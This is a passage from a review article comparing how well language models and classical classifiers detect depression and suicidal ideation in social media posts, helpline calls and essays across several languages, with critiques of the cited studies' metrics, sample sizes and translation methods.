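Size alone does not explain the results either. *BanglishDepYT* prompted Qwen2.5-7B, an open model slightly smaller than Ministral, to label 1,000 Bengali YouTube comments. It agreed with the human labels on 81% of them and had an F1 of 0.77 for the depressive ones. These scores are not directly comparable with those for the tweets, because the texts are different and a larger share of the comments are depressive. They do show that a 7B model can be useful in Bengali, so a developer who gets poor results from one small model may get better ones from another.

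### What fine-tuning adds, and where it does not help

Fine-tuning most helped the weakest model, Ministral, which gained 0.22 on average over its zero-shot scores, while R1 gained only 0.06. Three scores fell. On the Bengali tweets, LLaMA dropped from 0.73 to 0.65 and R1 from 0.66 to 0.64, and on the Thai tweets, Gemma 2 dropped from 0.76 to 0.75.

Raihan and colleagues mention LLaMA's drop in their results but conclude that F1 rose substantially "across all evaluated datasets". That is true only of the average over the four models, which rose from 0.62 to 0.67 in Bengali. Two of the four got worse, so a developer choosing one model can't rely on the average.

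A more serious weakness is the choice of comparison. The paper sets fine-tuned models against zero-shot prompts, when a developer could also have used a chain-of-thought prompt, which needs no labelled examples. Against that alternative, R1 looks like this:

| Dataset | R1, chain-of-thought | R1, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali, depression | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Thai, depression | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Thai, suicidal ideation | 0.84 | 0.74 |
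| Arabic, suicidal ideation | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| Arabic, depression | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Russian, depression | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Portuguese, suicidal ideation | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Spanish, suicidal ideation | 0.76 | 0.76 |

For R1, fine-tuning beat the better prompt on two datasets, tied on three and lost on three, though the Bengali tie depends on a score that may be a copying error. R1 was trained to reason before answering, and fine-tuning it on labels alone may have made it less likely to do so. Gemma 2 also did worse after fine-tuning on the Thai tweets, scoring 0.75 compared with 0.84 with chain-of-thought, but it improved on most of the other datasets.

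The fine-tuned models also beat the earlier systems on only two of seven datasets. They might have done better with training tailored to each dataset. Raihan and colleagues trained every model for three passes over the data with the same settings, but 1,068 Spanish tweets may need different training from 33,436 Thai sentences.

### A fairer contest in Portuguese

Studies that give every system the same test avoid most of these problems, and one of them uses the same Portuguese dataset. In *Comparative analysis of BERT-based and generative large language models* (2024), de Oliveira, Bessa and Teles set aside 100 sentences, half of them suicidal, and tested three fine-tuned encoders and three chatbots of the time on them. For the chatbots, they followed each sentence with a plain question in Portuguese asking whether it contained suicidal ideation.

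| System | Correct, of 100 | Suicidal sentences missed, of 50 | Other sentences wrong, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Bing (GPT-4) | 98 | 1 | 1 |
| BERTimbau-Large, Portuguese encoder | 96 | 1 | 3 |
| BERTimbau-Base, Portuguese encoder | 94 | 2 | 4 |
| Multilingual BERT | 87 | 4 | 9 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 81 | 19 | 0 |
| Google Bard | 62 | 6 | 32 |

Answers that settled on neither yes nor no count as errors here. There were 15 of these from Bard and 2 from Bing.

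These counts differ from what the paper reports because its results table swaps precision and recall. De Oliveira and colleagues credit ChatGPT-3.5 with a recall of 100% on suicidal sentences and call its performance at finding people at risk excellent. But they also write that it classified 81 sentences correctly, including all 50 of the non-suicidal ones. That leaves 31 correct out of 50 suicidal sentences, a recall of 62%. The same swap fits the figures for the other systems. The mistake is serious because a clinic that trusted the published figure would choose a detector that misses more than a third of suicidal messages.

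ChatGPT and Bard also show that models with similar F1 scores can make different kinds of errors. They scored 0.77 and 0.70 on suicidal sentences, but ChatGPT missed 19 of these sentences and raised no false alarms, while Bard missed 6 and flagged 32 harmless ones. Raihan and colleagues report only F1, so readers cannot tell which kind of error their LLMs made in any of the six languages.

GPT-4 and a fine-tuned Portuguese encoder are effectively tied at the top of the table, with a difference of only two sentences. The test was also easy, because the researchers discarded all 1,513 tweets on which the three psychologists labelling them disagreed, more than a quarter of the distinct tweets.

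In the later comparison by Raihan and colleagues, GPT-4o, a newer model than the one behind Bing, had a zero-shot F1 of only 0.86 on this dataset. About 29% of the full dataset is suicidal, compared with half of the 100 test sentences, but this explains very little of the gap, because a detector with Bing's error rates would still have an F1 of about 0.97 at the lower prevalence. The rest of the gap must come from the wording of the prompts, the choice of sentences or the models themselves. An LLM's score in a language evidently depends on more than the LLM and the language.

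### Bengali, translated and native

Chowdhury and colleagues compared three generations of systems on BSMDD, their translated dataset, testing the recurrent networks and encoders on 5,600 texts. The best recurrent network, a GRU that reads each text in both directions, was right 90.4% of the time. Unusually, the encoders scored lower, with sahajBERT at 86.7%, BanglaBERT at 86.0% and multilingual BERT at 82.3%. The researchers had reduced words to their roots and removed common words before training, which may have harmed the encoders because those models had learned from ordinary sentences.

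The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on Bengali examples to make DepGPT, which scored an F1 of 0.98 when prompted with two more examples. GPT-4 scored 0.94 with the same prompt, and the ordinary GPT-3.5 scored 0.90.

The LLMs did not take the 5,600-text test, however. Chowdhury and colleagues describe a separate, much smaller test set and give its size only in tokens, the fragments of text that an LLM processes. The few-shot scores fit a test of 49 texts, 25 of them depressive, almost exactly:

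| Model, few-shot | Reported accuracy | Texts correct, if there were 49 |
|---|---|---|
| DepGPT | 0.9796 | 48 |
| GPT-4 | 0.9388 | 46 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.8981 | 44 |
| Alpaca LoRA 7B, an open model | 0.8571 | 42 |

The reported precision and recall match the same counts. If this reconstruction is right, the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 got four more answers correct than the ordinary GPT-3.5 and two more than GPT-4, and the ordinary GPT-3.5 tied with the recurrent network. Forty-eight texts are too few to support a claim of "near-perfect" detection of depression in Bengali.

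*BanglishDepYT* tests models on comments that Bengali speakers wrote themselves. Two of the researchers, one with training in psychology, labelled a comment depressive if the writer was expressing their own emotional state. They therefore labelled "This song makes me cry every time" non-depressive. They settled disagreements by discussion and did not record how often they disagreed.

On a balanced test of 126 comments, a support vector machine (another classical classifier) using TF-IDF scores had an F1 of 0.857, and BanglaBERT had 0.862. The test was so small that one different answer would change a score by more than that gap. But the support vector machine depended much more on how the researchers prepared the text. A cleaning method that keeps romanised Bengali words and turns emoji into labels raised its F1 from 0.706 to 0.857, and BanglaBERT's only from 0.836 to 0.862. The gain may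 be smaller in ordinary use, because the researchers had picked 700 of the 1,000 labelled comments for features such as emoji and romanised words.

### Russian, with clinical diagnoses

The best-labeled data in these comparisons are Russian. For *Mental Disorders Detection in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024), Kuzmin, Strepetov and colleagues used 557 short essays on the topic "Myself, others, world". Patients with a clinical diagnosis of depression wrote 110 of them, and volunteers considered healthy wrote the rest. Raihan and colleagues cite this study as an example of English-only work, although all of its data are Russian.

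A second dataset pairs the messages of 224 VKontakte users with their scores on the Beck Depression Inventory. Users who scored 10 or less count as healthy and those who scored 30 or more as depressed. The dataset excludes people in between, which should make the two groups easier to tell apart.

Kuzmin and colleagues tested only open LLMs with 9 billion parameters or fewer because they did not want to send sensitive texts to outside companies. The figures below are F1 scores for the depressed group, taken from the system of each kind with the highest macro F1.

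| Kind of system | Essays, clinical diagnosis | VKontakte messages, questionnaire |
|---|---|---|
| Small LLM, fine-tuned | 0.81 | 0.53 |
| Classical classifier on linguistic features | 0.77 | 0.45 |
| Encoder, fine-tuned | 0.73 | 0.43 |
| Classical classifier on TF-IDF | 0.69 | 0.47 |
| Small LLM, prompted with five examples | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The linguistic features in the second row are 113 measurements of grammar, sentence structure and vocabulary. On the essays, a classifier using them came close to the fine-tuned LLM. The test portion contained 22 essays by patients, and over repeated runs the LLM found 17.2 of them on average and the classifier found 16.5. Prompting a small LLM without fine-tuning it worked much worse. Prompted without examples, Gemma 2 9B found 18 of the 22 patients but also flagged 34 of the 90 healthy writers.

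No system worked well on the VKontakte messages. The best one by macro F1 found 9 of the 18 depressed users in the test set and wrongly flagged 5 of the 27 healthy ones. Another model got a slightly higher F1 for the depressed group, 0.58, by flagging 44 of the 45 users. Kuzmin and colleagues conclude that LLMs cope better than other systems with small, noisy datasets. The results point that way, but the test compared many models on only 45 people, so luck may have played a large part in which one came first.

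The low scores have several possible causes, since a set of messages from one person's page is less coherent than an essay, and a questionnaire is a weaker standard than a diagnosis. The scores are still a reason for caution about the 0.87 that GPT-4o reached on the keyword-selected VKontakte posts.

### When a cheap classifier is enough

Most of the detectors that Bucur and colleagues found for languages other than English use features such as word counts with a classical classifier or an older neural network. These results suggest this is often a reasonable choice. Classical classifiers came within 0.04 of the best LLM on the Russian essays and equalled it on the Arabic depression tweets, and one matched an encoder on native Bengali text.

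In all three cases the developers had several hundred to several thousand labelled examples, and the test texts came from the same source as the training texts. Kuzmin and colleagues found that systems trained on the essays did not transfer well to the VKontakte messages. The TF-IDF classifier wrongly flagged about 69% of the healthy users, and the best fine-tuned LLM reached a macro F1 of only 0.54. A hospital that asks every new patient for the same short essay could reasonably use a simple classifier, but a company that wants to screen whatever people happen to write could not assume that the same classifier would work.

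Classical classifiers are cheaper than LLMs and better for privacy, because they run on an ordinary computer and the texts need not leave the clinic. Commercial LLMs charge by the token, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that OpenAI's models split Bengali into many more tokens than English, which made Bengali queries more expensive. Open LLMs also avoid sending texts to an outside company, but they need more expensive hardware than classical classifiers, and the smallest ones are unreliable without fine-tuning.

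Encoders are the usual middle option between older classifiers and large language models. Bucur and colleagues report that encoders built for one language often do better than multilingual ones, as they did in the Portuguese and translated Bengali tests. But an encoder's initial training text may matter more than the number of languages it covers. In *BanglishDepYT*, MuRIL, a multilingual encoder for Indian languages whose training text included romanised words, did about as well as a Bengali encoder that the researchers had trained further on 163,000 YouTube comments. Those comments included the test comments, without their labels, which may have given the Bengali encoder an unfair advantage.

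A large LLM is worth its price when there are few labelled examples or when the wording is too varied for a word list. Before paying for one, a developer should run it and a cheap classifier on the same held-out posts and count the at-risk posts each one misses. If the LLM finds 95 out of 100 and the classifier finds 80, the extra cost is easy to justify. If both find 95, the developer should compare how many false alarms each one leaves for a human to read.

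## Do the scores show that detection is worse in some languages?

The scores alone don't show that detection is worse in some languages. In tests by Raihan and colleagues, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with chain-of-thought prompts scored an F1 of 0.95 on Portuguese tweets and 0.79 on Spanish ones. But the two sets of tweets may differ in what people wrote, who labelled them and how many show risk. Each of these can change F1 even if the model recognises suicidal thinking equally well in both languages.

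### The same detector with fewer at-risk posts

Suppose that in every language, a detector flags 85% of at-risk posts and wrongly flags 10% of the others (its false-alarm rate). The table shows its results on 2,000 posts as the share of at-risk posts falls.

| At-risk posts | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Precision | F1 | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (50%) | 850 | 150 | 100 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
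| 500 (25%) | 425 | 75 | 150 | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 200 (10%) | 170 | 30 | 180 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 20 (1%) | 17 | 3 | 198 | 0.08 | 0.14 | 0.55 |

Recall stays at 0.85 throughout. Precision falls because the detector has fewer at-risk posts to find and more harmless ones to flag by mistake:

precision = (recall × prevalence) ÷ (recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence))

At 10% prevalence, precision is 0.085 ÷ (0.085 + 0.090), or 0.49. If one team tested the detector on Russian posts at 50% prevalence and another tested it on Bengali posts at 10%, they would report F1 scores of 0.87 and 0.62, even though it worked equally well in both languages.

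*On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance* (2020) shows that prevalence can even change which of two detectors looks better. Suppose a second, more cautious detector has a recall of 0.70 and a false-alarm rate of 0.03. At 50% prevalence its F1 is 0.81, below the first detector's 0.87. At 10% prevalence its F1 is 0.71, well above the first detector's.

One way to avoid this problem is to use balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless posts that the detector does not flag. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025) recommends it for LLMs that grade other models' output, because both F1 and macro F1 change with prevalence. Balanced accuracy would be 0.875 in every row of the table. But it doesn't show that, in the last row, someone would have to read 198 false alarms to find 17 people at risk. *Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) proposes recalculating precision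 and F1 as if every dataset had the same prevalence. The F1 scores that Raihan and colleagues report are not enough to apply either method.

But prevalence does not seem to explain the pattern in their results. The imaginary detector would score higher on the Thai blog sentences (0.87, with 51% positive) than on the Portuguese tweets (0.81, with 29% positive). Claude scored lower on the Thai sentences, at 0.80, than on the Portuguese tweets, at 0.95. If Claude's F1 is for the positive label, that gap would probably be wider if the two datasets had the same share of positives.

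### How large a gap chance can produce

A test set is a sample, and another sample from the same source would give a somewhat different score. For a recall of 0.85 measured on 100 at-risk posts, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 100) = 0.07

so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.78 to 0.92. A comparison of two languages has the error of both samples. With 100 at-risk posts in each, recall could differ by nearly 0.10 through chance alone.

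Many of the tests described so far are smaller than that. The Portuguese test by de Oliveira and colleagues had 50 suicidal sentences, and the Russian essay test had 22 essays by patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop in recall from 0.85 to 0.80, researchers would need about 900 at-risk posts in each language. If one post in ten shows risk, they would have to label about 9,000 posts per language to find that many.

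Larger samples reduce only this kind of error. The Russian dataset from Narynov and colleagues is so large that the margin of error on recall would be tiny, but the keyword search may still have made the test too easy.

### Two Thai datasets and a Spanish one

Claude's F1 scores vary almost as much within Thai as across all eight datasets. With chain-of-thought prompts, it scores 0.80 for depression in Thai blog sentences and 0.95 for suicidal ideation in Thai tweets, and its scores on all eight datasets run from 0.79 to 0.95. If F1 mainly reflected the language, a model should score about the same on both Thai datasets, but all seven models did better on the tweets than on the blog sentences, by 0.14 on average.

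The datasets differ in task, platform and length of text, and Hämäläinen and colleagues seem to have given each blog sentence the label of its whole post. Which of the Arabic datasets is easier depends on the model. With the same prompts, Gemini 2 Flash and Gemma 2 scored higher on the suicide tweets, while the other five models scored higher on the depression tweets.

The low score on Spanish is the hardest to explain by a shortage of text. Spanish is among the seven best-supplied languages in the ranking by Joshi and colleagues, yet the best score any LLM reached on the Spanish tweets was 0.84, the lowest of the eight. The best score on Portuguese, a closely related language with fewer resources, was 0.95.

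The Spanish dataset is also the smallest, but a shortage of training examples can't be the whole explanation, because the best zero-shot score was also lowest in Spanish. The tweets themselves may be the problem. Raihan and colleagues translated every dataset into English and back, then measured how closely the result matched the original in meaning. Spanish scored 0.36, while the other datasets scored between 0.72 and 0.86. Translation programs normally handle Spanish well, so either these tweets are unusual or something went wrong in processing them.

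Grouping the datasets by Joshi and colleagues' resource classes also gives no sign that scores are lower for languages with less data. The best LLM scores average 0.90 for Spanish and Arabic (class 5), 0.91 for Portuguese and Russian (class 4), and 0.90 for Bengali and Thai (class 3).

These figures are evidence against the idea that more text in a language means a higher F1, but they do not show that a shortage of text is harmless. Each class has only two or three datasets, and the datasets differ enough to hide a moderate effect of language. All six languages also have a good deal of digital text, and the comparison includes none of the more than 2,400 languages in the ranking's two lowest classes.

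### English posts translated into six languages

Researchers can remove the differences between datasets by testing a model on parallel text, which has the same content in several languages. In *Building Multilingual Datasets for Predicting Mental Health Severity through LLMs* (2024), Skianis, Doğruöz and Pavlopoulos used an LLM to translate two sets of English texts into Turkish, French, Portuguese, German, Greek and Finnish. One set has 3,553 Reddit posts labelled with four levels of depression severity, and the other has 500 texts labelled with five categories of suicide risk. The translations keep the original labels, so prevalence is also the same in every language.

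The table gives zero-shot results on the depression posts. Recall is for the 282 posts labelled severe.

| Language | GPT-3.5, macro F1 | GPT-3.5, recall on severe posts | GPT-4o-mini, macro F1 | GPT-4o-mini, recall on severe posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.17 | 0.71 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| German | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.48 |
| French | 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| Portuguese | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
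| Greek | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Finnish | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Turkish | 0.11 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.48 |

GPT-3.5 has its highest macro F1 in German, but it found only 35% of the severe posts in that language, compared with 71% in English. It scored higher in German because it overrated the severity of mild posts less often, and about 73% of the posts are in the lowest category. A clinic looking for people in serious trouble would much prefer the English version.

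All of these scores are also very low. A program that labelled every post "minimum" would have a macro F1 of 0.21, which is better than GPT-3.5 in English. When a model does this badly in its strongest language, small differences between languages are weak evidence of how a competent detector would behave. Skianis and colleagues also counted any answer without a recognisable label as "minimum", which could have raised the scores for languages in which the model often failed to answer properly.

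The languages rank differently on the suicide texts. GPT-3.5 had a macro F1 of 0.17 in English, 0.25 in German, 0.22 in Greek and 0.10 in Turkish. Skianis and colleagues write that scores dropped in every language other than English, but their results show higher scores in German, Greek and Finnish. With the newer GPT-4o-mini, scores ranged more narrowly, from 0.27 in Finnish to 0.34 in Portuguese, and Turkish tied with English at 0.32.

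A low Turkish score could mean that GPT-3.5 labels Turkish posts badly or that it translated the posts badly, since no native speaker checked the translations. Skianis and colleagues also translated the suicide texts back into English and had GPT-3.5 label them again. The texts translated back from Turkish scored 0.20, double their score in Turkish. The Turkish version must have kept most of the relevant meaning, so the low score probably came from GPT-3.5's labelling of Turkish.

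The same experiment shows a problem with using English as the reference. Posts translated into another language and back scored between 0.19 and 0.22, slightly higher than the original English. Translation seems to tidy up messy posts and make them easier for the model to label. Every version except the original English had this advantage.

A companion paper, *Leveraging LLMs for Translating and Classifying Mental Health Data* (Skianis, Doğruöz and Pavlopoulos, 2024), describes a post about a panic attack that ended in the emergency room. The correct label for the post is minimal depression, but GPT-3.5 rated the English version severe and the Greek version moderate. The Greek rating is closer only because it is milder, and the same tendency toward milder ratings would be dangerous with a post that really was severe.

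The translations also remain English speakers' posts, like those in the Bengali dataset BSMDD.

### English against Chinese

Xu and Hu (2026) also found a shift towards milder ratings, which is the main result of *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*. They used software to translate English social media posts into Chinese, then asked two LLMs, GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, to sort both versions into four levels of depression severity. Each model labelled each version 30 times, and they used its most frequent answer. Both languages have plenty of digital text, so a shortage of it is unlikely to explain any difference.

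GPT-4o was correct on 44.6% of the posts in English and 43.3% in Chinese. The reported error rates imply a test of about 1,000 posts, so the difference is about 13 posts. Two separate samples of that size could differ by three times as much by chance.

Because the posts were the same in both languages, Xu and Hu could compare the answers post by post. GPT-4o underestimated severity only in Chinese for 43 posts and only in English for 11. If language made no difference, these 54 posts would divide roughly evenly. A split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. For Qwen3, the counts were 46 and 17.

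Accuracy barely changed because GPT-4o overestimates severity more often than it underestimates it. It overestimated severity for 36.9% of the posts in English and 35.0% in Chinese, and underestimated it for 18.5% in English and 21.7% in Chinese. The milder ratings in Chinese therefore corrected some mistakes on less serious posts but added new ones, mostly on moderate and severe posts.

The choice of translator accounts for some of this. When Xu and Hu repeated the test with Google's translations and fewer runs, GPT-4o's counts changed from 43 and 11 to 24 and 15. A split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in five. Qwen3's counts remained further apart, at 33 and 10, and both models still gave lower ratings in Chinese on average.

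The English and Chinese instructions also do not match, which is a more serious problem. The English prompt includes "clear suicidal ideation" in its definition of severe. The Chinese prompt requires clear suicidal intent, a plan or recent self-harm for severe, and classes mild suicidal thoughts as moderate. A post that expresses suicidal thoughts but no intent or plan could therefore be severe by the English definition and moderate by the Chinese one. This difference alone might cause some of the underestimation. Giving the models Chinese posts with English instructions, and English posts with Chinese instructions, would reveal the effect, but changing the translator of the posts would not.

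Xu and Hu favour a cultural explanation for the shift. On most of their stigma questionnaires, the models' answers were more hostile to mental illness in Chinese than in English, perhaps because the models had learned attitudes from Chinese text. Xu and Hu may be right, but they did not test whether those attitudes affect the severity ratings, and the mismatched definitions are a simpler explanation for at least part of the shift.

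### Arabic helpline calls in English

Both of these studies start from English, whereas *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) starts from Arabic calls to Lebanon's national suicide prevention line. Operators ask callers a standard set of questions about suicidal thoughts, and the researchers took their labels from the operators' records. Speech recognition software turned the calls into Arabic transcripts, and an LLM translated them into English. The researchers then fine-tuned and tested five LLMs on each version.

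Ma and colleagues counted a caller as high-risk if the operator had recorded a method, some intent or a plan. The test set contained 18 such calls. The best Arabic system found 12 of them (67%, 95% interval 44% to 84%), and the best English system found 16 (89%, 95% interval 67% to 97%). Because the intervals overlap so much, Ma and colleagues rightly conclude that they cannot tell whether detection is worse in Arabic than in English.

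Those two systems also use different models. Comparing each model with itself is fairer. (At-risk callers in the table are those who reported a wish to be dead or general thoughts of suicide.)

| Model | High-risk calls found in Arabic, of 18 | In English, of 18 | At-risk calls found in Arabic, of 39 | In English, of 39 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 5 | 9 | 25 | 29 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8 | 13 | 25 | 31 |
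| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 16 | 27 | 30 |
| AceGPT 8B, specialised in Arabic | 6 | 14 | 28 | 30 |
| AceGPT 70B, specialised in Arabic | 12 | 12 | 29 | 30 |

No model found fewer calls in English, and macro F1 was higher in English in nine of the ten comparisons, so the models were not simply flagging more callers. Translation normally loses information, so if the models do better with it anyway, they probably handle Lebanese Arabic less well than English. This is some of the better evidence for a real language gap, but it is weaker than ten comparisons would suggest because all five models were tested on the same few callers. The translating LLM may also have repaired garbled passages in the transcripts, which would raise the English scores regardless of how well the models read Arabic.

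Ma and colleagues also found systems that had learned nothing useful but had similar macro F1 scores, including one that flagged no high-risk calls and scored 0.41 and another that flagged every call as at-risk and scored 0.34.

### One interview question in three countries

Researchers can avoid translation by collecting texts the same way in each country. *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models* (Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from people with a history of depression in London, Barcelona and Amsterdam. Participants described something they were looking forward to in the coming week, usually in about 30 words, and filled in the PHQ-8, an eight-item depression questionnaire. A score of 10 or more counted as high severity in all three languages.

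The researchers fed transcripts through seven language models and trained a small classifier on each model's output. They reduced the data to 208 samples per language, half of them high-severity, and repeated the experiment after also balancing age, gender or both. The figures below are balanced accuracy averaged over the seven models, on which guessing would score 0.50.

| What the researchers balanced | English | Spanish | Dutch |
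|---|---|---|---|
| Severity only | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Severity and age | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| Severity and gender | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Severity, age and gender | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Each language comes first at least once. Spanish does better than English in six of the seven models when only severity is balanced, but worse in all seven when age is balanced too. Perez-Toro and colleagues conclude that English generally did best, followed by Spanish and Dutch, but this order appears only in the last row, where the differences are small.

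Chance could easily cause such swings. Each test used 15% of the samples, or about 31 people, which gives a single run a margin of error of roughly 0.17 in either direction. The researchers averaged five runs, which reduces that margin somewhat. GPT-2, which was trained mainly on English, had the highest Spanish score of any model (0.76) before age balancing and fell below guessing (0.47) afterward. This is odd, because a model's knowledge of Spanish does not depend on the age of the speakers.

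The study's strength is that everyone answered the same question in their own words and filled in the same questionnaire. But the speakers were different in each language, and before balancing, the high-severity group in Barcelona had a higher average PHQ-8 score (16.3) than the groups in London (15.2) and Amsterdam (14.6). This may have made the Spanish groups easier to tell apart. Speech recognition may also make more mistakes in some languages than in others, and a PHQ-8 score of 10 may not mean the same thing in each country.

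### How to measure a language gap

A better design would combine these approaches, using posts that people wrote in each language and testing every post in both. Here are invented recall figures for English and Bengali:

| | Model reads the English version | Model reads the Bengali version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts written in English | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Posts written in Bengali | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.02 |

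In the first row, translation makes the Bengali version harder to judge, so the difference of 0.10 is the language gap plus the effect of translation. In the second row, translation makes the English version harder to judge, so the difference of 0.02 is the language gap minus that effect. If the effect is the same size in both directions, the language gap is the average of the two differences, 0.06.

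The table shows that when people write in their own language, the detector finds 88% of at-risk posts by English speakers and 76% of those by Bengali speakers, a gap of 12 percentage points. Half of this gap comes from the model's weaker Bengali. The other half remains whichever language the model reads the posts in, so it must come from the posts themselves, perhaps because Bengali speakers express distress in ways the model does not recognise. Better training in Bengali vocabulary and grammar might close the first half of the gap without reducing the second.

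Skianis and colleagues tested only posts first written in English, as did Xu and Hu. Ma and colleagues tested only posts first written in another language. Perez-Toro and colleagues compared texts in their original languages, so a difference in scores could come from the model's skill in each language or from differences between the speakers.

The researchers would have to collect posts the same way in both languages and have bilingual clinicians label them using the same criteria. Human translators should check the translations, because software makes mistakes with words that affect the label. *Iterative Large Language Model–Guided Sampling and Expert-Annotated Benchmark Corpus* reports that GPT-4 translated a term for self-harm by bleeding as "blood donation" in Korean posts about suicide. The clinicians should also label some of the translations without seeing the originals, to find out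 whether translation has changed the correct label.

Results should include recall and the false-alarm rate for each language, with margins of error. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question, as Xu and Hu did with languages, because this cancels out differences in question difficulty. LLMs can also give different answers to the same question. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that this variation usually adds more noise than the choice of questions does, so researchers should run each post through the model several times and average the results.

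A study in general medicine, *Language-Specific Differences in Large Language Model Diagnostic Reasoning* (Magdziarz Ibrahim-El-Nur, Kaczmarek and colleagues, 2026), comes close to this standard. It tested six LLMs on 30 unpublished patient cases in English and Polish, with professional translations, and two doctors scored every answer out of 24. GPT-5 averaged 19.2 in both languages, with a margin of about 2 points on the difference. Qwen2.5 scored 6.7 points lower in Polish than in English, and Llama 3.3 scored 5.0 points lower. Bielik, a model built for Polish, had no detectable gap, like GPT-5, but it averaged only about 11 points in each language.

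The size of the gap therefore depends on the model as well as the language. *Creating Multilingual Mental Health Dialogue Datasets* (2026) found something similar with artificial conversations about depression. GPT-4o-mini did almost as well in Bengali as in English, while a small Llama model did far worse. A developer who changes the model inside a detector would have to measure the gap again.

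## How does a shortage of training text weaken a detector?

Some of the models in those tests did better on Arabic calls and Turkish posts when these were translated into English, so they seem to read English better than other languages. The most likely cause is their general language training, which is unrelated to mental health. Models learn a language mainly from text that developers collect on the web, and the web has far more English than Arabic or Turkish.

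### How much web text each language has

Common Crawl, a nonprofit organisation, copies billions of web pages and lets anyone download them. *Structural Silence* (Roy and Roy, 2026) describes this collection as the most widely used source for training large models. Common Crawl's statistics count each page under the main language that a program called CLD2 detects.

The shares for the five languages come from different crawls. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (2026) reports that English had 40.6% of pages in the July 2026 crawl and Arabic had 0.65%. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) gives Thai 0.37% in the March crawl. *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* (Vaughan, 2025) reports that Russian had 6.1% of Common Crawl in September 2025.

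For Bengali, *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) gives only a range, 0.1% to 1%. *MuBench* (2025) gives more exact figures, but they count tokens instead of pages and are averages over three crawls from 2022 to 2024. The last column below gives an alternative estimate for the whole web from *www state of multilingualism* by OBDILCI, an observatory that tracks languages online.

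| Language | Common Crawl pages | Common Crawl tokens, 2022–2024 | Pages on the whole web, OBDILCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 40.6% | – | 20.1% |
| Russian | 6.1% | 9.16% | 3.75% |
| Arabic | 0.65% | 0.78% | 3.65% |
| Thai | 0.37% | 0.64% | 0.67% |
| Bengali | 0.1% to 1% | 0.18% | 1.48% |

English has about 60 times as many Common Crawl pages as Arabic and 110 times as many as Thai. If Bengali's share of pages is close to its share of tokens, English has more than 200 times as many pages as Bengali. The number of speakers explains little of these gaps. *MuBench* counts 242 million native speakers of Bengali and 38 million of Thai, yet Thai has more than three times as many tokens.

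If OBDILCI's figures are right, Bengali is much less scarce on the web. They may be right, and Burkert and colleagues warn that CLD2 probably undercounts pages in some non-Latin scripts. But a model trained on Common Crawl does not benefit from text that Common Crawl has not collected.

The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *Lost in Translation* (2023) reports that web data in languages with less available text is more often pornographic or nonsensical, and that the clean part often comes from Wikipedia, the Bible or parliamentary proceedings. A model trained on such sources could learn formal Bengali well but have little exposure to the way people complain in everyday life. Of the 163,217 YouTube comments collected for *BanglishDepYT*, 22.4% contain emoji or emoticons, 16.6% contain words stretched for emphasis and 7.9% contain Bengali words in Latin letters.

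### Why Bengali and Thai take more tokens

Before a model processes a text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens from a fixed list. Developers usually build the list by byte pair encoding, which starts with single bytes, the units in which computers store text. It repeatedly finds the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a large sample of text and adds the pair to the list as a new token, until the list is full. GPT-4's list has about 100,000 tokens. If the sample is mostly English, most of the tokens will be English words and parts of words.

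Bengali and Thai also start from further behind, because each of their characters takes three bytes and an English letter takes one. The same harmless sentence shows the difference:

| | English | Bengali | Thai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | I drink tea | আমি চা খাই | ฉันดื่มชา |
| Characters, including spaces and vowel signs | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Bytes | 11 | 26 | 27 |

The byte counts are the most tokens that such a tokeniser could use. A tokeniser with all three English words on its list uses 3 tokens for the English sentence. If its list had no Bengali or Thai, it would use 26 and 27 tokens for the Bengali and Thai sentences. Real tokenisers include some Bengali and Thai, so the true counts are lower and depend on the model. Roy and Roy give the example of a programmer's error message, "list index out of range", which takes 5 tokens in English and 13 in Bengali.

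For longer texts, researchers divide the number of tokens in one language by the number in English for the same content. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) did this with 120 translated programming exercises. Bengali needed 1.56 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4o's tokeniser, but 4.5 times as many with the tokenisers of two open models, Qwen2.5 and Mistral-7B. Posts about distress might give somewhat different ratios.

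A shortage of text only partly explains these ratios. *Do All Languages Cost the Same?* (2023) found that ChatGPT's tokeniser split some Latin-alphabet languages with little text into fewer pieces than better-supplied languages in other scripts. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (2026) gives Hindi a ratio of 4.78 with GPT-4's tokeniser and 1.79 with Mistral-Nemo's, a later open model from the same company as Mistral-7B. Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, has a ratio between 1.33 and 1.36 with every tokeniser listed.

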